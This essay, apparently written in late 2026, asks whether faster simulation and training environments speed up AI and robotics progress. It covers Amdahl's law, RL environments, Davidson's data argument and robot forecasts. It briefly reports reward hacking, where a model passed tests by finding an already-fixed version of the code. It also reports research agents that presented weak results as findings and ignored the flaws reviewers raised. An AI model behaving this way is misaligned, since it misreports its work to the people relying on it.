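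*VCBench* (2026) tested nine of these models on changes missing from their training data and found that they generalized poorly, even though the models had trained on other cells of the same type. When training had included neither gene in an altered pair, two simple reference models were among the best at predicting whether gene activity would rise or fall. All nine did better on at least one measure when training had covered more of the genes in a combination.

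The roughly 20,000 human genes form about 200 million possible pairs, more than the number of calculations in OMol25. Chemists could label that many cases by running calculations on idle servers, but biologists have to grow cells and measure them.

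## Whether faster simulation means faster AI progress

The claim that simulation speeds up AI can refer to a single skill, a whole field, or AI progress overall. Simulation helps machines learn some skills sooner, and has cut the training of walking robots from days to minutes. A whole field, such as robotics, speeds up only if the step that simulation shortens was limiting its progress. Biologists who have to grow cells for every experiment, for example, gain little from faster computers. AI progress as a whole speeds up only if the result also helps researchers build the next AI system.

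### Amdahl's law and the development cycle

The formula given earlier for a training run, known as Amdahl's law, also applies to a whole development cycle, from an idea to a tested product. It is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can be divided among them. If a simulator takes over a fraction $p$ of the cycle and does that part $k$ times faster, the whole cycle becomes $1/((1-p) + p/k)$ times faster.

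Suppose a robotics team needs ten days to get from an idea to a tested policy, and eight of those days go to work that a simulator can do 1,000 times faster. The eight days shrink to about 12 minutes, but the other two days remain, so the whole cycle is about 5 times faster. Speeding up the simulator further could save at most another 12 minutes per cycle.

| Share of the cycle a simulator can do | Simulator 10 times faster | Simulator 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
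|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Once a simulator is fast, making it more accurate helps more than making it faster. If 80% of the cycle is in simulation, raising the simulator's speedup from 10 to 1,000 times makes the whole cycle only 40% faster. At the higher speed, raising the simulated share from 80% to 95% makes the cycle almost four times as fast, but a team can do that only if it trusts the simulator with work it used to do on the robot. Genesis AI spent a year checking its simulator against real robots, which is the kind of work that builds this trust.

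The law assumes that the team does the same work in every cycle. Teams with a fast simulator usually do more, for example by testing each policy on hundreds of tasks. The cycle may then take as long as before, but the developers learn more from it.

### The work that stays in real time

Praveen Selvaraj and Ville Kuosmanen go through robotics step by step in SoTA Letters' *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*. They class model training as fast, and think data collection could become fast too if simulators or world models prove accurate enough. Hardware design is getting faster because coding agents can define the shapes of parts in code.

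Robot maintenance is not getting faster. A robot works only while all its parts work. If it has 300 parts that each fail once in ten years on average, a failure will stop it about every 12 days, and a replacement motor may take two weeks to arrive. Teams can also wait days or weeks for real-robot results on a new version of a policy. Selvaraj and Kuosmanen have a reason to stress this delay, because they are building a fleet of robots for other teams to test on. But the length of robot trials supports their point, since telling an 80% success rate from an 85% one takes about 15 hours of robot time per policy.

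More robots can shorten some of this work. A hundred arms finish those 15 hours in nine minutes, and a larger fleet of cars collects its safety miles sooner. But adding robots doesn't speed up other processes. If a gearbox takes a year to wear out, engineers have to wait a year to observe the wear, unless they find a reliable way to wear it out faster.

### Why software skills came first

A language model that practices fixing a bug uses the same files and tools as a programmer, and when it runs the program, it gets the program's real output. The developer can restore the files afterward at almost no cost and run thousands of copies at once. Because the practice environment is real, almost the whole cycle can run as fast as the computers allow.

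In mathematics, as in programming, a computer can often check the answer. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, wrote in June 2025 that reinforcement learning had worked best in areas with such verifiable rewards. OpenAI's o1, which began the current wave of this training, improved most in those areas.

Even in software, the check on a model's work can be wrong. In the terms of the simulation lemma, the transition error is zero, but a reward error remains. A clumsy repair may pass a test suite as easily as a good one. A model may also pass by cheating, which is known as reward hacking. In one recorded case, a model found the later version of the project, in which programmers had already fixed the bug.

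Better coding models also help build the next AI system by writing better training software. Selvaraj and Kuosmanen point out that a better robot doesn't design or train its successor. It contributes only the data it records. Physical Intelligence is trying to use such data by running robots in a chocolate factory and training on their experience. But Construction Physics notes that very few AI-controlled robots do real work so far, and that recordings of repetitive work are much less useful for training. Faster physics engines therefore do little for AI progress as a whole, and practice environments for software and office work matter far more.

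### Practice environments for language models

Like the simulators used to train robots, these environments determine what the model can do and what happens as a result. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores the attempt. In early 2026, Barber and Denain described the business in Epoch AI's newsletter after interviewing 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build environments. Their examples include a copy of Airbnb's website where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a spreadsheet program where it must build a pivot table.

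Spending has grown quickly. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Scale AI supplies training data to large AI companies, and reinforcement learning went from probably less than a quarter of its training work to more than half in six months, according to *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, February 2026). Smaller firms have joined in, including Bespoke Labs, which builds environments for training and testing agents (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

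Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a lab spends $2,400 on computing per task if it uses the task in five training runs. A badly made task wastes that money, though Mechanize sells tasks and so profits from this argument.

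Barber and Denain's interviewees found it hard to make more tasks without lowering their quality. Finding experts is manageable, but supervising them is difficult, and some contractors let language models do the work. Copies of websites are often too buggy to use, which is an ordinary reality gap. Tasks also can't be too hard, because training compares a model's attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing if they all fail. Labs want a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts contains at least one success only about 73% of the time.

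Developers are now automating the work of building environments, mostly for coding, according to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026). In one system, an agent builds the environment, another writes the tests and a third describes the problem. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) treats the number of environments as something to scale up, like model size, and cites collections of 400 and of more than 1,000.

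Once the software exists, these environments take few tokens to make. The methods compared in *Envs-FORGE* (2026) used 2.27 to 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 environments that passed automatic checks, or under 30,000 tokens each. About half of the generated tasks were left out of the final 100. Gu and colleagues' agent used 28.1 million tokens to build one simulated scene for cutting a lemon. That is about a thousand times as many, though the two counts may not include the same things. The difference helps explain why robots have far fewer practice environments than coding models.

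A language model can also simulate the environment by writing what a website or tool would return. This avoids programming the environment but has the same weakness as other learned simulators. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) warns that long runs can drift into situations no real system could produce, because the model doesn't track the state consistently. *SPADE* (2026) instead keeps the environments as executable programs and trains the model that writes them together with the model that practices in them, so that the environments get harder as the practicing model improves.

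More environments don't obviously solve tasks that nobody can grade. Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months to sell training data, convinced that language models generalize poorly. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports Ho's view that most work depends heavily on context and is hard to turn into a gradable exercise. A recording shows one good way to do a job, but not whether another way would have worked. Ho expects labs to spend more than $100 billion collecting targeted data. Chetan Rane of Scale AI also sees "fundamental limitations" in how far reinforcement learning generalizes, though Rane says it generalizes to some extent.

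### Davidson's argument about data

If AI systems need a separate environment or dataset for every kind of work, automating the economy could take decades of data collection. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues against this conclusion in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). The essay, from September, concerns a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI algorithms without needing more chips. The part of it that bears on physical and office work goes roughly like this:

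1. AI systems that have become better than people at AI research develop a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. They work in a data center, mostly on digital tasks.
2. The algorithm also works on real jobs, because learning algorithms carry over between domains even though trained networks don't.
3. Synthetic data, and perhaps simulations of real workflows, reduce the amount of real data that the algorithm needs.
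4. For each job, 1,000 people record their screens and wear head cameras. Within four months, they have recorded 300 years of experience.

Davidson guesses that in competitive industries, AI would then learn to automate most work within a year.

### Whether algorithms carry over to physical tasks

Davidson's examples are AlphaZero, which learned several games with one method, and the Transformer, a network design developed for text and later used for images, sound and robots. AlphaZero is weak evidence about physical work because its games all have exact simulators. The Transformer carried over to robots but didn't remove the shortage of robot data. Davidson would reply that the Transformer needs too many examples in any domain, and that the new algorithm would fix this.

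*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a small version of the proposed experiment, in which a program searched for a learning rule using only toy environments. The rule it found learned complex Atari video games reasonably well and had developed its own substitute for the critic's estimates. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (Jackson et al., 2023) reports that such rules still lose performance in unfamiliar environments, and that choosing practice levels on which the rule fell furthest short reduced the loss. The new rule practiced only in grid worlds and did significantly better on Atari than the earlier one.

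An algorithm's settings transfer much less well than its general design. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that the best settings for one Atari game often do badly on another, and that the ranking of settings sometimes reverses completely. The best settings also changed when the same algorithm received more data. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) cites a method that appeared to beat an older one, Rainbow, until other researchers tuned Rainbow properly and it performed much better than the newer method.

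According to *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the paper on Dreamer, moving an algorithm from video games to robots usually takes substantial effort, expertise and computing power. The researchers designed Dreamer to work without retuning, and it has taught a real robot to walk in an hour. That result is about the best existing evidence for Davidson's second step, but walking is the skill that transfers most easily. For other physical skills, somebody would probably have to tune the algorithm on real robots, in real time.

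Davidson expects some of this. The plan is to develop algorithms on some digital tasks, test them on very different digital tasks and a few real ones, and repeat until they transfer well. This is sensible, and the human brain learned to read and do mathematics even though evolution used no comparable procedure. However, even very different digital tasks can share features that physical work lacks, such as an exact reset after every failure.

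Researchers test new algorithms in small training runs before paying for a large one, which is also a kind of simulation. Some ideas, including the Transformer, work only at large scale, as Davidson and James Tillman discuss in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). A small run can therefore make a good idea look useless. Davidson's essay concedes that this problem could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion, but counts it as a shortage of computing power rather than data.

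### How much real data would remain

The evidence on simulation partly supports the third step. In Fang and colleagues' bowl-stacking task, 8 real demonstrations combined with simulated and human data matched 160 real ones. That was one tabletop task, and a simulator can get properties such as a door's stiffness only from measurements. Davidson calls high-fidelity simulation of real workflows the more speculative option. He also acknowledges that models often learn less from synthetic data than from human data, and that mixing in some human data often works better than using synthetic data alone.

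The 300 years are working years. In four months of full-time work, 1,000 people would record about 700,000 hours, more than the half million hours that Generalist had announced by April 2026. At its late 2025 pace, Generalist would need 70 weeks to produce that much, and the plan requires that much for every job. The amount is large, but a rich company could collect it.

If a person needs three years to learn a job, 300 years is 100 times as much experience. In a footnote to the version in Forethought's newsletter, Davidson estimates that today's language models learn from 100,000 to a million times more tokens than a person ever processes. By that estimate, AI would still have to become 1,000 to 10,000 times better at learning from few examples. The true requirement is probably smaller, because a model doesn't have to relearn language for every job. But at today's efficiency, recording workers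 wouldn't be enough, so almost everything depends on the new algorithm.

Head-camera recordings of physical work also lack data on forces and failed alternatives. Practice on real machines can supply both, but only in real time. An accurate simulator could supply them faster, and simulation would contribute most to the plan by doing so.

Companies may also refuse to hand over recordings of their work. Davidson regards this as the bigger uncertainty and gives an example with three sandwich companies that each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profit rises from $3 to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, but the third company controls the only scarce input and takes $4. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they earned before. If all three sell and split the $9 equally, each gets $3, so each would rather be the one that holds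 out and gets $4.

Davidson isn't sure how realistic this example is, and expects companies to accept private deals in which an AI trains on their data and works only for them. AIs would then learn more slowly than they would from pooled data.

### What Davidson concedes

The essay distinguishes data quantity from quality and coverage. Researchers can reuse the same data to run more experiments on new algorithms, so Davidson doesn't expect quantity to delay an explosion in AI progress.

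The quality of training data becomes harder to improve above the level of human experts. Up to that level, companies can pay experts to demonstrate their skills or have a model rebuild software that people have already written. Beyond it, AI has to construct better examples than any that exist. Davidson thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

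AI would have little training data on the new methods it invents. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles and programs, and no such library would exist for whatever replaces it. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax". It would slow progress by about the same proportion at each stage, so progress would still accelerate. For example, an intelligence explosion that would have taken four months to reach somewhat-superhuman AI and one more to reach superintelligence might take six months and then one and a half.

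Davidson's largest concession is that missing data might significantly delay the automation of AI research itself. If reinforcement learning keeps generalizing poorly, companies may have to build environments for most parts of a researcher's job, and the shortage of good environments would then determine when the explosion could start. One reader of the essay suggested that judging which ideas are promising in a changing field may itself require learning from few examples. In that case, AI would need the efficient learning algorithm before it could do the research meant to find it. Davidson answers that AI could reach human parity without that algorithm by working fast, running many copies and checking its work constantly.

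### Open-ended research

An experiment from August 2026 bears on this disagreement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, a separate GPU budget, and internet access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

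The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 1 and 2 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small datasets they had made themselves and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half the budget unspent. When reviews by other AI systems pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. A second model with different software failed in nearly all the same ways.

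Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and companies have released stronger models since the tests with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But the pattern fits how these models are trained. Software environments can reward a model for getting an experiment to run, but they have no reliable way to reward it for noticing that the experiment was the wrong one.

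The writer Ramez Naam reports similar evidence from inside AI companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Benchmarks favor clear-cut problems because a program has to be able to grade them. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could handle at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026, Naam reports, than extrapolations from benchmarks suggested. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

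### Organizations and physical experiments

Even an AI that is excellent at research has to reach the rest of the economy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organizations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. By Amdahl's law, if a drug takes ten years to develop and trials take six of them, discovering it instantly makes the whole process only 1.7 times faster.

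They treat the trials as something that can change, however, and ask what prevents companies from doing more of the testing on computers and how regulators could change their procedures. In terms of Amdahl's law, they want to raise $p$, and a simulator can do that only if regulators trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made a broader case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which also changed the world without behaving like a new species.

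Physical experiments would limit progress even if every organization cooperated. *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, an opinion column in News India Times, argues that AI has advanced where data is plentiful and feedback is fast and clear, as in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting. Curing cancer requires experiments on living systems that can take years to respond. The column also cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. The project would have saved very little money if the physicists had worked for free.

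The same column mentions an early success of simulation. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money, but his design, which had worked as a small model, fell into the Potomac River at full size. The Wright brothers tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, a physical simulator, and made constant corrections in flight. The wind tunnel saved them much building and crashing, but they still needed to test the airplane in the air.

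This contradicts Davidson less directly than it may seem to. Davidson and Kapoor's group both expect AI to keep improving quickly, and both think organizations could slow its adoption, but they disagree about for how long. Davidson expects competitors to force reluctant companies to adopt AI soon after the first one does, whereas Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to shape the pace throughout. The essay's timetable is also for learning jobs that people already do, which can be recorded. No one can record how a new drug affects patients over five years until five years have passed.

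Davidson's view would gain strong support if an algorithm developed entirely on digital tasks let a robot learn an unfamiliar skill, such as folding a shirt, from as few examples as a person needs. Robotics would then depend much less on both recordings and simulators. Nobody has demonstrated such an algorithm yet.

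## Forecasts of when the gains will arrive

No algorithm yet learns as quickly as people do, so forecasters have to guess how much data robots need, how much of it simulators can supply, and whether today's robot hands are good enough. Their estimates of when robots will handle objects well range from the end of 2026 to after 2036.

### What robots could do in early 2026

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed robots on 14 tasks for Epoch AI. Only two of the tasks, picking items in warehouses and maneuvering underwater, had reached full commercial use. Food delivery and carrying people through buildings were in limited pilots. Robots did three others reasonably well in laboratories. They had severe limits on the remaining seven, and had managed only fragments of cooking a simple meal or assembling IKEA furniture.

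| Task | Success rate | Speed compared with a person | Worked with new objects or places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in warehouses | over 99% | close to human | Yes |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts (Physical Intelligence) | 95% | about 5 times slower | Yes |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt (Figure AI) | 95% | 4 times slower | Not shown |
| Threading shoelaces (ByteDance) | 83% | 5 times slower | Not shown |
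| Household challenges, such as using a key (Physical Intelligence) | 52% on average | about 5 times slower with the key | Not shown for the key |

The warehouse figure comes from interviews with roboticists, and the developers reported the other figures. Rivière and Denain consider the last column the most important, because most demonstrations show a robot that its developers trained for one task in one setting. They worry less about speed, because a robot that takes three times as long as a person but works 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in almost seven hours.

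Simulation has contributed most to teaching robots to move from place to place. Rivière and Denain say one reason navigation is ahead of object handling is that simulated training transfers more reliably to real robots. They also point out that a robot can be 10 centimeters off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Among companies working on handling, Skild AI pretrains its models on very large simulations of many robot bodies, while Generalist and Physical Intelligence rely mainly on real-world recordings. The Toyota Research Institute used simulation to test a pretrained model against models trained for a single task, with 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. The pretrained model did as well or better on nearly every task.

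### Gemini Robotics 2.5 at Mercedes-Benz

The strongest factory result since then came from Google DeepMind, which announced its newest robot model on November 10 (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Apollo 2, a humanoid built by Apptronik, used the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took loose metal brackets out of bins and put them on trays in the order each vehicle needed (Infobae, *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz*, 2026). It succeeded 96% of the time in what DeepMind calls a pilot.

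At that rate, one attempt in 25 fails, so the robot is still less reliable than the warehouse systems. The task also resembles warehouse picking, because the factory controls the parts, the bins and the lighting. A general model did the job after a few weeks of extra training, which is new.

Simulation was part of that training. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), the language model Gemini 4 Argon turned a scene filmed with real cameras into a digital twin and generated thousands of simulated trials from it. DeepMind combined these with real demonstrations and also used 5,000 hours of recordings that include touch. Infobae reports no comparison with a model trained without the simulated trials, so how much they contributed to the 96% is unknown.

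Finer work is much less reliable. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists DeepMind's July results for the previous version on an Apollo robot with five-fingered hands. The robot succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb, 36% at screwing one in, 44% at tying a trash bag, 40% at a task with a ziplock bag and 32% at one with a dustpan. DeepMind reports that version 2.5 succeeds 30% to 100% more often than its predecessor, depending on the task, and works 20% to 30% faster.

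### Dated predictions

The boldest forecast came in early 2026, when the newsletter writer Jacob Rintamaki wrote in *The One Nine Thesis* that robots could handle objects at human speed, with 90% reliability in general real-world use, by the end of the year. He reasoned that developers could scale up many inputs at once, including simulation, internet video, head-camera recordings, teleoperation and the computing a robot uses while it acts. The humanoid maker 1X had obtained new behaviors with only 900 hours of head-camera video and 70 hours of teleoperation, and Rintamaki thought some of these inputs could grow more than a hundredfold within the year.

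In a Dwarkesh Podcast episode published in September 2025, Sergey Levine, who argues that simulators and other substitutes can't replace real robot data, gave a median estimate of 2030 for robots that run households entirely on their own. The estimate depends on robots learning while they work.

NVIDIA's Jensen Huang puts more weight on generated data. In January 2025 he presented the company's first Cosmos world models as a way to produce it, and said a "ChatGPT moment" for general robotics was just around the corner. He gave no year or success rate for this, and NVIDIA sells the chips that developers would need.

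Rodney Brooks, a cofounder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, expects much slower progress. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that he calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) repeats his March 2025 forecast that deployable dexterity "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". His reason, given in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, is that companies train robots largely on video, which doesn't record what a person's fingertips feel.

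Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that the roboticist Benjie Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks at least six, which means 2032 or later. He changed his mind after Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 household challenges for robots that he had posted in September 2025, such as spreading peanut butter and opening a door with a key. He had expected the hardest to take a year to a year and a half, and the company completed the 11 within months.

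### Reworking Goldberg's 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg's 100,000 years isn't a forecast in this sense. He gives no date for general-purpose robots and only writes that he hopes to live to see them. But his calculation is useful for finding out which assumptions matter. If $D$ is the 100,000 years of experience that he counts behind a large vision-language model, the wait for robots to catch up is

$$T = \frac{D}{e\,r\,(1 + g\,w)}$$

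Here $r$ is the number of years of real recordings that developers collect per calendar year, and $e$ is the amount of experience the vision-language model had divided by the amount a robot needs. For every real hour, developers add $g$ generated hours, each worth a fraction $w$ of a real one. Goldberg's figure assumes that $r$ and $e$ are 1 and $g$ is 0.

| Assumptions | Wait |
|---|---|
| One year of recordings per calendar year (Goldberg, 2025) | 100,000 years |
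| Generalist's pace in late 2025, about 59 years of recordings per calendar year | 1,700 years |
| The same, plus 10 generated hours per real hour, each worth a tenth of a real one | 840 years |
| The same, with each generated hour worth a full real one | 150 years |
| 100 times Generalist's pace, no generated data | 17 years |
| Generalist's pace, and robots need 100 times less experience | 17 years |
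| 100 times Generalist's pace, and robots need 100 times less experience | 2 months |

Valuing a generated hour at a tenth of a real one matches DREAM's results, and valuing the two equally roughly matches DemoFoundry's results on three simple tasks. By DemoFoundry's figures, generating ten hours for each of Generalist's real hours would occupy about 18,000 H100s all year and cost almost $500 million. That would shorten the wait by a factor of 11 at best, and by much less for tasks with cloth or latches, which physics engines simulate poorly.

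Hiring more people to record data could do more. A hundred times Generalist's pace would be a million hours a week, which would take 25,000 people recording full time. Rintamaki puts the price of good real-world data at $40 to $60 an hour and considers a company that relies on buying it unsustainable. At $50 an hour, all 100,000 years of data would cost about $44 billion, which is too much for any robotics start-up but not for the largest technology companies.

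If worldwide collection started at Generalist's late 2025 pace and doubled every year, it would reach a total of 100,000 years of recordings around the end of 2035. By late 2030, Levine's median date, the total would be about 2,700 years. For Levine's date to hold, robots would have to manage with almost 40 times less experience than Goldberg assumes, or collection would have to grow nearly fivefold every year.

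Nobody knows the right value of $e$, and there probably isn't a single one. Holson estimates that each step toward generalization, such as working with a different table, lighting or sock, takes about ten times more data. Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years is a little more than three such steps beyond Generalist's 57 years of data, but a robot that only does one hotel's laundry may not need any of them.

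Goldberg advises against waiting. He would combine learned models with "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning separate modules for geometry, planning and control that engineers can test and replace one at a time. Robots built this way can start paid work sooner and collect data while they do it. He cites Ambi Robotics as an example. Its sorting machines already collect data at work, even though they drop a package a few times an hour and need a person to help.

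### Forethought's industrial explosion

Robots could also build the robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from May of that year, describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. It would go through three phases:

1. AI systems direct human workers, for example through phones with cameras and microphones that let an AI follow the work and give advice. Forethought estimates that better workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs would together raise physical output about tenfold.
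2. Robots and other machines replace human physical labor, including the labor of making more robots.
3. Very small machines take over, because small things replicate faster than large ones.

For the second phase, Forethought estimates how long the number of robots would first take to double. One method is based on American manufacturing, which uses physical capital worth about twice what the sector produces in a year. The sector would therefore need about two years to reproduce that capital, and AI management might cut that to a year or less.

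The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. If it works day and night and is as productive as the best workers, it does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year. A machine costing about $100,000 would then produce $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Including the construction of new factories raises the estimate to between one and two years, and using cheap AI labor to build the robots lowers it to about one year. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Forethought calls its figure tentative, and one line in its appendix gives "a few years" instead.

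Growth would then speed up as robots got cheaper to make. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the first doubling takes $D_0$ years and the growth rate doubles after every $k$ doublings, a simplified version of the whole process takes

$$k D_0\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots\right) \le 2\,k D_0$$

If the first doubling takes one year, this gives a limit of 2, 6 or 10 years for $k$ = 1, 3 or 5. If it takes three years, the limits are 6, 18 and 30 years. The first $k$ doublings, when robots are still scarce, take half of that time, so the uncertain length of the first doubling matters more than how fast robots could eventually replicate. Forethought estimates that eventual speed at days or weeks per doubling, based on the breeding rates of fruit flies and rats, and its calculations ignore shortages of materials.

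The estimate starts when AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies. Forethought says physical work will be automated after office work partly because data about physical tasks is expensive to collect, but the doubling time doesn't include that cost. Better simulators would therefore bring forward the start of the second phase without shortening the first doubling. The first phase might also help, since workers who wear cameras to get advice would produce the kind of recordings that Tom Davidson wants to train AI on.

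### Forecasts that have come due

Rintamaki's forecast has less than four weeks left and will almost certainly fail. Even if DeepMind's newest model doubled the July success rates on the four hardest hand tasks, the largest gain DeepMind reports, they would reach only 64% to 88%. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites a finding in Stanford's AI Index that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. That share depends heavily on which tasks a test includes, but it is far above 10%. Robots do exceed 90% success on many tasks that developers have trained them for, including Generalist's and the one at Mercedes-Benz. But they are not yet general-purpose, and they do most tasks more slowly than people.

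Holson acknowledges that he was too pessimistic about demonstrations. But Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in only about half of their attempts at his challenges, so the result is weaker evidence of when anyone could buy such a robot.

Brooks has graded his January 2018 predictions every year. In the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he marked two more as correct, 18 months early. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and that none would carry packages from a vehicle to inside the front door. He is very likely right about both. However, most of his predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date. These fail only if it happens sooner, so a forecaster can protect such a record by choosing late dates. Brooks thinks he was, if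 anything, slightly too optimistic.

Whether one of Brooks's open predictions holds depends on the definition of "driverless". In 2018 he wrote that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Many of Waymo's passengers would say they already use one, but Brooks objects that the cars don't fully drive themselves, because remote staff can give them instructions.

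### Why the remaining forecasts differ

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Brooks compares robot hands with human hands, while Levine asks whether a robot can run a household. Rivière and Denain rate folding laundry and tidying a bedroom as the household tasks closest to deployment, and robots already do both with simple grippers. Robots could therefore become useful at home around 2030 and still have hands that Brooks would call pathetic in 2036.

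Forecasters also disagree about hardware. If Brooks is right that dexterity requires touch sensing, more simulated practice won't make today's robots dexterous. A simulator can record every contact force, but a hand without touch sensors can't measure those forces on a real object. Holson once agreed that some of his tasks would need force sensing. Physical Intelligence did them with cameras alone, including one near the fingers that shows how the rubber tips and the object deform under pressure. DeepMind, however, added touch data to its newest model. Cameras seem to be enough for handling peanut butter, but nobody has shown that they are enough for everything a hand does.

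Goldberg and Huang disagree mostly about the reality gap. Goldberg distrusts simulations of robots handling objects, so he looks for data from robots at work, while Huang expects computing to supply much of the data that robots can't collect. For rigid objects on tables, the results now favor Huang more than they did when Goldberg wrote in 2025, because generated demonstrations have come close to matching real ones.

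Levine's forecast of 2030 relies little on simulators but heavily on data efficiency. It will be wrong if robots need nearly as much experience as language models, unless the number of deployed robots grows quickly. That growth depends on hardware, because robots must be built and be good enough for somebody to pay for before they can collect data. Brooks also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to stand next to without new mechanical designs. Holson shares some of this concern and prefers wheeled robots, which don't fall over when they lose power.

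A robot that works in demonstrations still takes time to become a product. Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but Holson couldn't buy a ride until 2024. If home robots took the same 15 years from their 2025 demonstrations, they would arrive in 2040. The wait should be shorter because dropping a cup is less serious than crashing a car, and simulated tests can find many failures before a customer does. But a home robot has to work in kitchens that its developers have never seen or modeled, whereas Waymo could map its cities first.
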